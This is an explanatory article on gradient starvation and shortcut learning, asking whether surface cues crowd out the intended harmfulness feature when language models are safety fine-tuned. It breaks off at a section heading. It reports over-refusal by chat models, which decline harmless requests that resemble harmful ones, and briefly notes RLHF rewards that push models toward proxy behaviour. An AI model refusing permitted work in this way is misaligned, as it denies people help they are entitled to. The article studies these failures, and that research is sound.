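# Gradient starvation and whether easy-to-learn proxies crowd out intended behaviour during fine-tuning

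## What does it mean for a proxy to crowd out intended behaviour?

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns one feature that predicts the right answers in its training data, and its errors become so small that the signal driving learning fades before it has learned other useful features. A feature here is any property of the input that a network can use to predict the right output. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named the effect, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020) gave a fuller mathematical account. The experiments in both papers used toy problems and image classifiers.

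Whether the same thing happens in language models is a separate question, and it matters most when developers train a model to behave safely. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests. Harmfulness is then the intended feature, the property the model should act on. But the harmful requests in a training set usually share other properties, such as alarming words. A property that accompanies the intended feature in training but can occur without it elsewhere is a proxy, or surface cue. A model that learned only to refuse alarming words would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, and it might well answer a dangerous request phrased in mild language.

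### How a language model learns

Given some text, a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the wider the gap between the top logit and the rest, the more confident the prediction.

The loss measures how far the model's outputs on the training examples are from the outputs the trainer wanted. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each of the model's adjustable numbers moved slightly. Training repeatedly nudges these numbers to lower the loss, and the numbers whose gradient is close to zero hardly move.

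Most language-model training uses cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability and almost zero when that probability is close to 1. So an example that the model already predicts correctly with high probability contributes almost nothing to further learning.

The model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model prompted to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

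Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer worth imitating. For safety training, some of these pairs consist of a harmful prompt and a refusal.

Developers can also train a model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these choices to score answers. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative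 to the rejected one. Whether the gradient shrinks toward zero in these methods, as it does with cross-entropy, depends on the details of their losses.

### The chess book with red arrows

Pezeshki and colleagues explain the problem with a thought experiment. A network trains on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can reach zero loss on the book's games either by learning to play chess or by learning to follow the arrows, but only learning chess would help it with a book that has no arrows. Without other information, the network will typically learn to follow the arrows because that is simpler.

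Once the arrow alone predicts every move, the loss and its gradient are near zero, so training no longer pushes the network towards learning chess, even though the page still contains all the information about how to play. Learning the arrows is, in their words, "not an issue per se", since a network that had learned both could follow the arrow where there was one and work out the move where there wasn't. The problem is that the network then fails to learn chess, which only shows once the arrows are gone. If every future book had reliable arrows, skipping chess might even help, since a network that learns fewer features has fewer chances to fit chance patterns in its data.

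The example comes from *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020), which uses two second-hand chess books and draws a different conclusion. One book has red arrows in it and the other has handwritten solutions. A network trained on both can learn a separate shortcut for each book and still not play chess. The paper proposes favouring whatever works in both books, and the arrows work in only one. Pezeshki and colleagues reply that one book should be enough, since it already contains what the network needs to learn chess. They attribute the failure to training that stops before the network learns this, rather than to data that don't show which lesson the trainer intended.

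### From chess moves to refusals

The same can happen in refusal training, with requests in place of chess positions and "refuse" in place of the best move. If the harmful prompts in the training set share certain words or a certain layout, those features can serve as a proxy, like the arrows.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cues can be harmless. One of its harmful prompts asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Most of the wording is harmless, including "Can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product". Because fine-tuning pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, the model can learn to associate the harmless parts with refusing too. Such a harmless phrase or event is called a refusal trigger. In another example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents creates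 a trigger about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely. A model that refuses this second request is over-refusing, which means refusing something harmless, often because it resembles something harmful.

People often joked about over-refusal in the chat models of 2023. Lambert quotes one that was asked how to kill a Linux process and declined to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such refusals have become less common as developers narrowed what they wanted models to refuse and built benchmarks for over-refusal, but the recent experiments show that ordinary safety fine-tuning still produces them.

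### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest conclusion to draw from a refusal like that is that the model relies on a proxy, so that the word "kill" drives the refusal and a milder verb would have got an answer. Even this conclusion needs care. Lambert warns against attributing such cases to training alone, because they also reflect the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that come before the user's message. Many chat products also run separate filters that can block a request before the main model sees it.

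The model's reliance on a proxy doesn't establish that it never learned the intended feature, which would mean that nothing inside it distinguishes ending a process from ending a life. The experiment that accompanied the term "gradient starvation" illustrates why. Tachet des Combes and colleagues took photographs of cats and dogs, brightened the dogs, darkened the cats and trained a network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new photographs with the same alteration and 43.2% on untouched ones. They concluded that the network used brightness exclusively and had not learned whiskers or outlines. The scores show that it relied on brightness, but a network that had learned a fair amount about whiskers and gave brightness far more weight could have done just as badly, because untouched photographs also vary in brightness and it would still have classified a pale cat as a dog.

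A network can also learn a proxy without the proxy dominating its predictions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), with colours that mostly indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test, while training with a loss they had modified to counter starvation reached 68.4%. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, which means both had learned the colour cue thoroughly. The network trained with the modified loss did better because it could also use the shapes, and its predictions were less confident when it had only colour to go on.

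Crowding out can also mean something stronger than reliance on the proxy or absence of the intended feature: that the model failed to learn the intended feature because it learned the proxy, and would have succeeded under the same training without the proxy. Gradient starvation is one such causal claim, in which the proxy reduces the loss so much that too little gradient remains for learning anything else. Showing that a safety-trained model reacts to alarming words is fairly easy, but it provides almost no evidence about whether those words kept the model from learning the intended feature.

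### What else could explain the failure

The training data may fit both the proxy and the intended feature, so that the data can't show which one the trainer meant. This is underspecification, and it also occurs in the chess book example. Xue and colleagues tested an extreme case by taking a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been removed and fine-tuning it only on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The model went from refusing under 4% of harmless requests like the filing-cabinet one to refusing all of them. Starvation isn't needed to explain that result, since "always refuse" fits such data perfectly.

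The natural remedy for underspecification is data in which one feature appears without the other. Xue and colleagues rewrote their harmful prompts into 248 harmless ones that kept the same phrases, and trained the model to answer those. Compared with a training mix that included about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, this cut refusals of school maths problems from 95.75% to 0.99%. However, on one benchmark the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. The maths refusals are also slightly hard to explain by shared phrases. Maths homework has very little wording in common with requests about burglary, so something broader than particular trigger phrases was probably involved.

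Underspecification and starvation can easily occur together. Underspecification explains why a model that only follows arrows is consistent with the data, and starvation explains why training produced that model when it could have produced one that also plays chess.

Alternatively, the intended behaviour may simply be hard to learn. A small network trained on a short chess book might never learn to play, with or without the arrows, and Parascandolo and colleagues say that the lesson shared by all the books may be difficult to model. Judging harm can likewise require extensive knowledge of chemistry, law or what people tend to do with a given answer. If that is the obstacle, removing the surface cues from the training data would leave the model without the cues and still unable to judge harm. Learning to do so would take more data or a more capable model, perhaps one that had already learned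 the relevant features in pretraining.

In RLHF, the reward itself may also favour the proxy. A reward model's score is at best correlated with what users want. Lambert lists some of the results: long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and even strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. In such cases there is plenty of gradient, but it pushes the model towards the wrong behaviour. A model fully able to tell a harmless request from a harmful one would still learn to refuse everything containing "kill" if refusing scored higher. Only a better reward fixes this. Prolonging the training signal, the obvious treatment for starvation, would make the problem worse.

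Training a model to refuse harmful prompts can also make it refuse harmless ones, because a training step that makes refusal more likely for one prompt does the same for any prompt the network processes in a similar way. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. As the models refused more of the harmful prompts, they also refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled them. By the end, the two larger models refused over 90% of the harmful prompts, and all three refused over 20% of the look-alikes. One look-alike asked about eliminating jobs at a company, while its harmful counterpart asked about "terminating" people the user disliked. The measured similarity between the two kinds of prompt was high throughout training. This is nearly the opposite of gradient starvation,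 since the problem comes from a strong gradient that affects too many prompts. Lu and colleagues therefore add a stage before safety training that pushes the internal representations of the two kinds of prompt apart.

Finally, the model may have learned the intended feature, but other features that contribute to the logits may outweigh it. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied why models keep refusing harmless requests even when the training labels are right. They plotted the internal activations of a Llama 2 chat model. Harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes formed visibly different groups at layer 13, but the groups increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to a few, so an overlap doesn't prove that the distinction has gone, and the separation at layer 13 might reflect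 some difference between the two sets of prompts other than harm. Still, the pattern fits poorly with a model that never learned to tell them apart. If the middle of the network already makes the distinction, more training on what counts as harmful may be wasted effort, and the useful work is to get the later layers to act on it.

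## How does learning one feature stop another from being learned?

Gradient starvation occurs even in logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by an adjustable weight, adds the results to get a logit, and converts the logit into a probability. With two features, basic arithmetic is enough to show the effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the classifier must tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and every training example contains two features. For a harmful request the proxy has the value 3 and the intended feature has the value 1. For a harmless request the values are −3 and −1. Both features always point to the right answer, and they differ only in strength. Since the two classes mirror each other, it is enough to follow a harmful request:

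logit = 3 × (proxy weight) + 1 × (intended weight)

The classifier's probability for "harmful" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Both weights start at zero, so p starts at 50%.

With cross-entropy loss, each training step raises a weight in proportion to the feature's value times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The factor 1 − p is the same for both weights, so the proxy's weight always grows three times as fast. At any point in training, the weights are therefore 3c and c for some number c, and the logit is 9c + c = 10c, of which the proxy supplies 90%. The proxy is three times as strong but has nine times the influence, because its weight grows three times as fast and each unit of that weight adds three times as much to the logit.

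When the classifier reaches 99% confidence, the logit is about 4.6, and the intended feature accounts for 0.46 of that.

| Harmful request with | Logit | Probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| both features, as in training | 4.6 | 99% |
| the intended feature alone | 0.46 | 61% |
| the two features in conflict | −3.7 | 2.5% |

By this point 1 − p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, so each example moves the weights a fiftieth as much as it did at the start.

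If the training steps are very small, the equations have an exact solution, which shows how much the proxy slows learning of the intended feature. Without the proxy, the classifier needs about ten times as many steps to reach 99% as it does with both features, but it gets there on the intended feature alone. After that same number of steps with the proxy present, the intended feature on its own reaches only 67%. The proxy causes this crowding out, since the training is otherwise identical. More training would eventually bring the intended feature to 99% on its own, but that would take nearly a billion billion times as long as the classifier took to reach 99% with both features.

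Starvation explains why the intended feature's weight is so small in absolute terms, but not why the proxy's weight is three times larger. That ratio is there from the first step, before the gradient has faded, and it never changes, so the classifier will follow the proxy when the two features conflict, however long training lasts. It still classifies requests with only the intended feature correctly, but by a small margin, so a test that counted correct answers on those requests would give it a perfect score.

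### When one feature is rarer than the other

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a similar result for features that differ in how often they occur. In their setup, every example of one class contains a common feature, and a fraction λ of those examples also contains a rare one. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so any example with the rare feature must belong to the first class.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The proof assumes that each unit initially responds to only one of the classes, and this reduces the problem to three numbers: α, the sensitivity to the common feature; β, the sensitivity to the rare one; and z, the weight that carries the unit's signal to the output. They write the growth rates as

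α′ = λ · z/(1 + e^(z(α+β))) + (1 − λ) · z/(1 + e^(zα))

β′ = λ · z/(1 + e^(z(α+β)))

The rare feature only gets updates from examples that contain it. Those examples also contain the common feature, so as α grows, the denominator of β′ grows too and β slows down. Meanwhile α gets an extra push from the examples without the rare feature. The network is less confident about these, so their push is at least as large as it would be with α + β in the exponent. Making that substitution gives the key inequality of the proof:

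α′ ≥ β′/λ

If one example in ten has the rare feature, the sensitivity to the common feature, α, grows at least ten times as fast as the sensitivity to the rare one, β. If α also starts at least ten times as large as β, then β never exceeds λα, which here is a tenth of α.

Now suppose training stops once the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The last examples to get there contain only the common feature, so at that moment zα = log((1 − δ)/δ). The rare feature by itself can supply at most λ times this logit, so the network's confidence in an input with only the rare feature is at most

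1/(1 + e^(−λ log((1−δ)/δ)))

| Examples with the rare feature | Training stops at 99% | Training stops at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | 71% | 86% |
| 10% | 61% | 72% |
| 1% | 51% | 52% |

(The original table labels the stopping points δ, but its values are 1 − δ.) The 61% is the same as in the worked example because the weaker feature supplied a tenth of the logit in both cases.

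The theorem limits how much the network has learned about the rare feature when training stops. The limit rises with further training, though very slowly when the feature is rare, so the theorem doesn't rule out the feature being learned eventually. In the top row of the table, a feature present in half the examples is learned fairly well. Tachet des Combes and colleagues concede that the head start given to the common feature is "partly unfair". A version of the theorem without the head start has an extra term, which is small if the initial weights are small.

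The researchers tested this in practice with the brightened dogs and darkened cats. They squeezed the pixel values of the cat pictures into the range 0 to 127 and those of the dog pictures into 128 to 255, using 12,500 pictures of each animal. The network resembled VGG16, a standard image classifier, and had no regularisation (added constraints that discourage overfitting). Because it did so badly on unaltered photographs, they concluded that "the most frequent feature starved all the others".

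The brightness cue clearly did damage, since a small four-layer network in *Gradient Starvation* scored 95% when it learned cats and dogs from ordinary photographs. But brightness is also much easier to compute than the presence of whiskers, so the experiment can't show that frequency, the subject of the theorem, was responsible. Squeezing the pixel values also halved the contrast of every training picture, and that mismatch with real photographs could explain some of the drop in performance on them.

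### The two moons

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this more cleanly by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, known as the two-moons problem. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical position of a point. When they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them with a margin of 0.1, the network used only horizontal position, even though the points still formed two crescents.

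The shift changed what the network learned only by making the horizontal feature sufficient by itself; the vertical feature was no harder to learn than before. The resulting boundary ran very close to some training points, so a small disturbance could push one across it. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation and a different optimiser all failed to bring back the curve.

On its own, this result could just mean that the network settled for the simpler of two adequate solutions, with the fading gradient playing no particular role. A further run with a penalty on large logits makes starvation more plausible. The penalty stops the network from becoming very confident on one feature, and with it the network learned the curved boundary in the separable arrangement too.

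### Starvation as a formal property

To turn this into a theorem, Pezeshki and colleagues needed a definition of "feature" that didn't depend on human labels such as "whiskers". They took it from neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. In an extremely wide network, training changes each parameter so little that the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. One can then describe the network by a matrix with a row for each training example and a column for each parameter. Each entry shows how much the output for that example changes when that parameter moves slightly. The NTK measures how similar two examples' rows are, and so how much training on one example changes the output for the other.

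Flipping the sign of the rows for one class makes positive values always mean "towards the right answer". Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into independent patterns, is then applied, and each pattern is called a feature. A feature consists of a direction in which the adjustable numbers can move, a strength s, and a list of how much the feature contributes to each example. The network's response to the feature, z, measures how much the network uses it.

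By their definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger leaves the fully trained network with a smaller response to j:

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

The asterisk marks the value at the end of training. The published definition uses the index i in both places, which would describe a feature starving itself, but the theorem that follows makes clear that the two indices should differ.

Theorem 2 concerns two features in a linearised network trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Feature 1 contributes most to the network's output on one example and feature 2 contributes most on another, but each also contributes a little on the other's example. If feature 1 is the stronger, strengthening it further reduces the network's final response to feature 2.

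At the end of training, the response to a feature is proportional to its squared strength times the error left on the examples, with each example's error weighted by how much the feature contributes to that example. When feature 1 gets stronger, it also reduces the error on feature 2's example, which leaves less error to sustain the response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with two data points. When they raised the strength of feature 1 from 2 to 6 and kept feature 2 at 2, the response to feature 1 rose and the response to feature 2 fell.

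Any decrease in how much a feature is learned counts as starvation under the definition, even if the feature's gradient doesn't nearly vanish. The proof covers only cases where the features overlap slightly, and the decrease is also small in those cases. The researchers expect serious harm only where feature strengths differ greatly.

The theorem's features also may not match the ones people care about. In the worked example, every row of the matrix is (3, 1), so singular value decomposition finds one pattern, a blend of the proxy and the intended feature. Under the formal definition, that blend is the only feature, so there is no other feature for it to starve. A proxy and an intended feature can be separate patterns only if they vary at least partly independently in the training data, and they may barely do so in a set of harmful prompts that all contain alarming words.

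### When starvation helps

The mathematics is the same whichever feature the trainer wanted. If the intended feature in the worked example had a strength of 3 and the proxy a strength of 1, the classifier would give the right label a probability of 97.5% when the two conflicted. A model that quickly learned to recognise harm would likewise have little gradient left for learning that harmful prompts in its training set often began with "Can you help me".

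Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation may partly explain why neural networks generalise well. A large network has enough capacity to memorise quirks of individual examples, but features shared by many examples reduce the loss first and leave little gradient for learning the quirks. This is a form of implicit regularisation, a constraint that arises from training without anyone adding it. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture the same. The effect helps only while the features learned first stay reliable.

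### Does the theory apply to large models?

Theorem 2 assumes a linearised network, two overlapping features and two classes, and *Gradient Starvation* focuses mainly on data that the network can separate perfectly. Linearisation is the biggest obstacle to applying the theorem to language models, because a linearised network can only adjust how much it uses the features it has at the start, while ordinary training can also build new ones. The paper's image experiments used ordinary training, so something like the effect does occur outside the theorem's conditions, but the proof doesn't cover those experiments.

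LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) did not use the linear approximation in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They studied a two-layer network trained on inputs with many entries, each +1 or −1. The intended feature is whether two particular entries differ (exclusive or, XOR), which the network can compute only by combining them. The proxy is a third entry that nearly always matches the label. They proved that if exceptions are rare enough, the network ends up almost always right when the proxy agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn XOR without the proxy, so the theorem supports the causal claim.

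The proof also distinguishes learning one feature first from starving another. Early on, both features grow exponentially, and XOR lags because it starts from a much weaker signal, not because the proxy is holding it back. Later, as the network becomes confident on the many examples where the proxy works, XOR's growth shrinks exponentially with that confidence.

The theorem requires the share of exceptions to approach zero as the inputs get longer. With a fixed share, the proxy's weight eventually grows too large to fit the exceptions, so training reduces it and XOR may catch up. In simulations with 100 entries per input, several hidden units learned XOR around step 500 while others kept the proxy. A simplified calculation for a single unit gives XOR a growth rate of 2q(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q), where q is the share of exceptions. The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and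 0.09 when 1% are. LaBonte and Muthukumar leave a full proof of this recovery open.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already observed such a recovery in small networks. Even when the proxy agreed with the intended feature in 99% of examples, a network with an unlimited supply of fresh data eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. The proxy slowed this learning, especially if the proxy was simple or highly reliable. When the dataset was limited, the slower learning led to worse final performance. Fine-tuning is usually short and uses limited data, so a delay there could do as much practical harm as permanent starvation.

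Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, apply the term "gradient starvation" to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but they describe a different mechanism. A transformer's attention weights, which add up to 1, set how much information it takes from each earlier token. If nearly all the attention goes to one token, the gradient for attending to any other is tiny. In their small transformer trained on artificial computer code, attention first settled on punctuation and keywords. The gradients for variable names stayed low while the loss was still high, so a falling loss can't have been the cause. Those gradients later rose sharply, and the model eventually learned to track the variables.

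Zhao and Du also argue that learning syntax suppresses deeper dependencies because the loss is much steeper in the directions that correspond to syntax. This is a weaker explanation of crowding out, because in their approximation the error in each direction shrinks at its own rate, regardless of the others. The steep directions slow learning in the shallow ones only by limiting how large a training step can safely be.

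### Relying on a proxy without starvation

Starvation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for proxy reliance, because the reliance can persist after long training even in a simple case. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always gave the right label. Another, the proxy, was ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier was right on every training example, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹. Its accuracy was still below 40% on test data where the proxy was wrong 90% of the time.

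Roughly 100 of the training examples contradicted the proxy, and the classifier fitted them by memorising their noise. These examples would have produced plenty of gradient while they were misclassified, but the classifier still ended up relying more on the proxy than on the perfect feature.

Puli and colleagues attribute the effect to the solution that training approaches. When a linear classifier can separate its data perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, which puts every example at least a set distance on the right side of the boundary with the smallest possible weights. A small weight on a very large feature provides a lot of that distance, and small weights on the noise inputs can correct the examples that feature gets wrong. Longer training only brings the classifier closer to this solution. In the worked example, the max-margin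 solution has the same fixed 3-to-1 ratio, so more training never changes it.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, agree that cross-entropy training can produce this bias but dispute that it is the only major cause. They analyse linear networks on clustered data, where most examples belong to large clusters that share the proxy and a few belong to small clusters that contradict it. They define features as eigenfunctions of the NTK, which are patterns across the data. Each pattern's eigenvalue determines how fast the network learns it. Patterns associated with the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the proxy first. This confirms the order of learning described in the starvation papers.

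They also find that the proxy keeps its extra influence after training has finished, even with squared-error loss, which measures the squared distance from a target value and has no preference for large margins. If the cluster centres point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a cluster's pattern is

πm/(v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average scatter within clusters. Take two clusters with 45% and 5% of the data and m = 1. With a scatter of 1, the large cluster's pattern gets about 6.5 times the weight of the small one's. With a scatter of 0.01 it gets only 1.2 times as much. When the data are noisy, a large weight on the small cluster's pattern adds noise to the output for every example and improves only a few of them.

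Lim and colleagues direct their argument at the max-margin account, but it also bears directly on starvation. Under squared-error loss, a linearised network learns each pattern independently, so strengthening one doesn't reduce the response to another. Starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues define it therefore can't occur, and they conjecture that this is why models trained with squared error have seemed more robust. Yet the reliance on the proxy remains. When the worked example is trained with squared error towards a target of 1, its weights settle at 0.3 and 0.1, and the proxy still supplies 90% of the output. Lim and colleagues also show that a very strong penalty on large logits leads to the same balance of features as squared error, so the penalty can't remove this remaining reliance.

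Their evidence from larger networks is more limited. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to identify birds whose backgrounds usually matched their type, and to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In both cases, the proxy labels lined up better with the fast-learning patterns of the NTK than the true labels did. But they chose the proxy labels by looking at what the trained network predicted on the test images, so those labels were likely to be easy for the network to learn.

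## Which features win, and what happens to the ones that lose?

In the theory, the stronger feature wins. But the theory doesn't cover what makes a feature strong in a real network, and it describes losing only as a smaller response by the network to that feature. Researchers have studied both questions by training networks from scratch on data they built themselves, so that they knew which features each example contained and how often each feature predicted the right answer.

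### Two equally reliable features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some datasets two of these properties always went together, so every triangle might be red, and either property was enough to predict the label. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and then tested what the networks had learned using decoders, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activations. They trained the decoders on pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, so the decoders couldn't use colour to predict shape.

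Colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. Untrained networks, whose weights were still random, showed the same ranking. Random weights pass on a surprising amount of information about a picture. For example, a decoder could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer before training.

Training sometimes reduced the information a network held about the losing feature. After AlexNet trained on matched shapes and colours, shape was less decodable from two of its layers than it had been before training. A vanishing gradient can't explain this by itself, because a feature that receives no gradient should stay about as decodable as it was. Either the weight changes that helped with colour damaged the shape information, or weight decay did. Competition between the features may not be necessary, since networks trained to recognise colour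 also lost information about shape when shape was unrelated to the label.

### When the easier feature is less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen also built a task in which preferring the easier feature could reduce accuracy from the start. Each input had 32 bits. Half of them carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which depended on whether two particular bits differed (XOR again). The hard feature gave the right answer 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the easy one from 50%, which is useless, to 100%. The two features' errors were independent, so whenever the easy feature was right less than 90% of the time, the best policy was to follow the hard feature and ignore the easy one.

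When the easy feature was right 50% of the time, the five-layer network used the hard feature, so it could learn XOR from the 256 training examples. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network used the hard one less, and at 80% it already preferred the easy one. Only the reliability of the easy feature had changed, so this is good evidence of crowding out in the causal sense. It is weaker evidence of starvation, because a feature that is right 80% of the time gets about 50 of the 256 examples wrong, and those examples would have kept producing gradient until the network memorised them.

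Decoders could reliably find the hard feature only in networks that were using it. A nonlinear decoder, trained on 2,048 examples, did only slightly better than a linear one. A decoder could recover individual input bits about 80% of the time, but the network apparently hadn't combined them into XOR. A failed decoder can't prove that a feature is absent, but this result comes closer than most experiments to showing that a network never learned the more reliable feature.

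The feature learned first didn't always win. When the easy feature was right only 65% of the time, the network learned it first, then relied on it less as it learned the hard one.

### Scrambling one feature at a time

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the output. "Simplest" is hard to define, but in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which it can be measured by counting the cut-offs needed to separate the classes. Each feature in their main datasets is a single number. For a linear feature, one class lies above zero and the other below, so one cut-off is enough. For a slab feature, the classes alternate in bands along the number line. Five bands need four cut-offs and seven need six, so a feature with more bands is less simple.

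Each of the 50,000 examples in one dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-band features. Any one of the 50 features was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled some of them by replacing their values with those of other examples chosen at random. They then measured the network's AUC, which is how well its outputs separate the two classes. A perfect AUC is 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5.

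| Features scrambled | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| The linear feature | 0.5 |
| All 49 slab features | 1.0 |

Scrambling every feature except the linear one left even the networks' logits almost unchanged, so the networks were almost entirely ignoring the other features, not just giving them less weight. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and in related tests it didn't change with a different optimiser or with dropout (randomly switching off units during training). It also held when there were 249 slab features and only one linear feature.

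When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy. This control matters more than the scrambling because it shows that the slabs were not too hard to learn. Scrambling shows only which features affect the output, so it can't detect a slab feature that a network might represent but never use.

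The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a 0 always above a car and a 1 always above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy without the digit.

One version of the experiment limited the linear feature to at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-band features still gave 100%. Networks trained on 40,000 examples scored about 95% on new data, and their accuracy fell to chance when the linear feature was scrambled. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and reported the best result. Accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong, even though any one of the seven-band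 features was enough to classify every example correctly.

Averaging the outputs of several networks can improve accuracy if the networks rely on different features. When all the features were equally complex slabs, averaging ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, from roughly 75%. But when the data included a linear feature that was right 75% of the time, every network relied on it and misclassified the same examples, so averaging ten networks still gave 75% accuracy. With adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, networks combined several of the simpler features but used none of the complex ones. When the alterations were large enough to make the simpler features unreliable, training failed altogether.

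### Predictivity and availability

"Strong" and "easy" can each refer to more than one property of a feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish predictivity from availability. Predictivity is how often a feature gives the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature, regardless of how well it predicts. They point out that the measure of strength in *Gradient Starvation* combines the two properties.

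Their datasets let the researchers change a feature's availability and its predictivity separately. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the proxy, which a fixed procedure spreads across 100 inputs. Multiplying one of the numbers by a constant makes that feature more available but no more predictive. The researchers trained each network on 3,200 examples and compared it with the statistically best classifier for the same data, which uses the proxy exactly as much as its predictivity justifies.

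When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that was more available. If the proxy was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, they relied too heavily on a proxy that was correct 85% of the time when its scale was 64 times that of the intended feature. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear units between their layers, showed much less bias.

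That last result seems to contradict the worked example of logistic regression, where a linear classifier gave a feature three times as strong nine times the influence. The difference probably comes from the data. In the worked example both features were always right, so there were no mistakes to correct the balance. Here both features are sometimes wrong, and the mistakes keep producing gradient until the weights reach the best balance. For a linear classifier that balance doesn't depend on scale, because a weight 64 times smaller exactly offsets a feature 64 times as large.

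The researchers' own explanation uses the NTK. They rescale each feature slightly and ask how much the shape of the learned function changes. The kernel of a linear network has only one pattern with a nonzero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature makes the output larger or smaller without changing its shape. By this measure neither feature counts for more. The kernel of a ReLU network has a second pattern, which depends on the length of the input and its angle to the average example. Rescaling a feature now changes the mix of the two patterns, and the network turns out to be more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

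a × μ

where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. In their setup a feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84. So the less predictive feature wins once its scale is about 1.5 times as large. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative. It therefore gives the direction of the bias but hardly shows that the bias is large.

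Photographs gave similar results. A ResNet-18 trained to identify birds relied on the background more than the background's predictivity justified. When the researchers made the background less available, by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour, the network identified more of the birds that appeared against the wrong kind of background. These changes are useful because they alter how much a network relies on a proxy without changing the proxy's predictivity.

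In these terms, an alarming word is probably highly available to a language model because it may be a single token, whereas harmful intent usually depends on the combination of many words. But availability also depends on the network, so pretraining can change it.

### A losing feature can still be present

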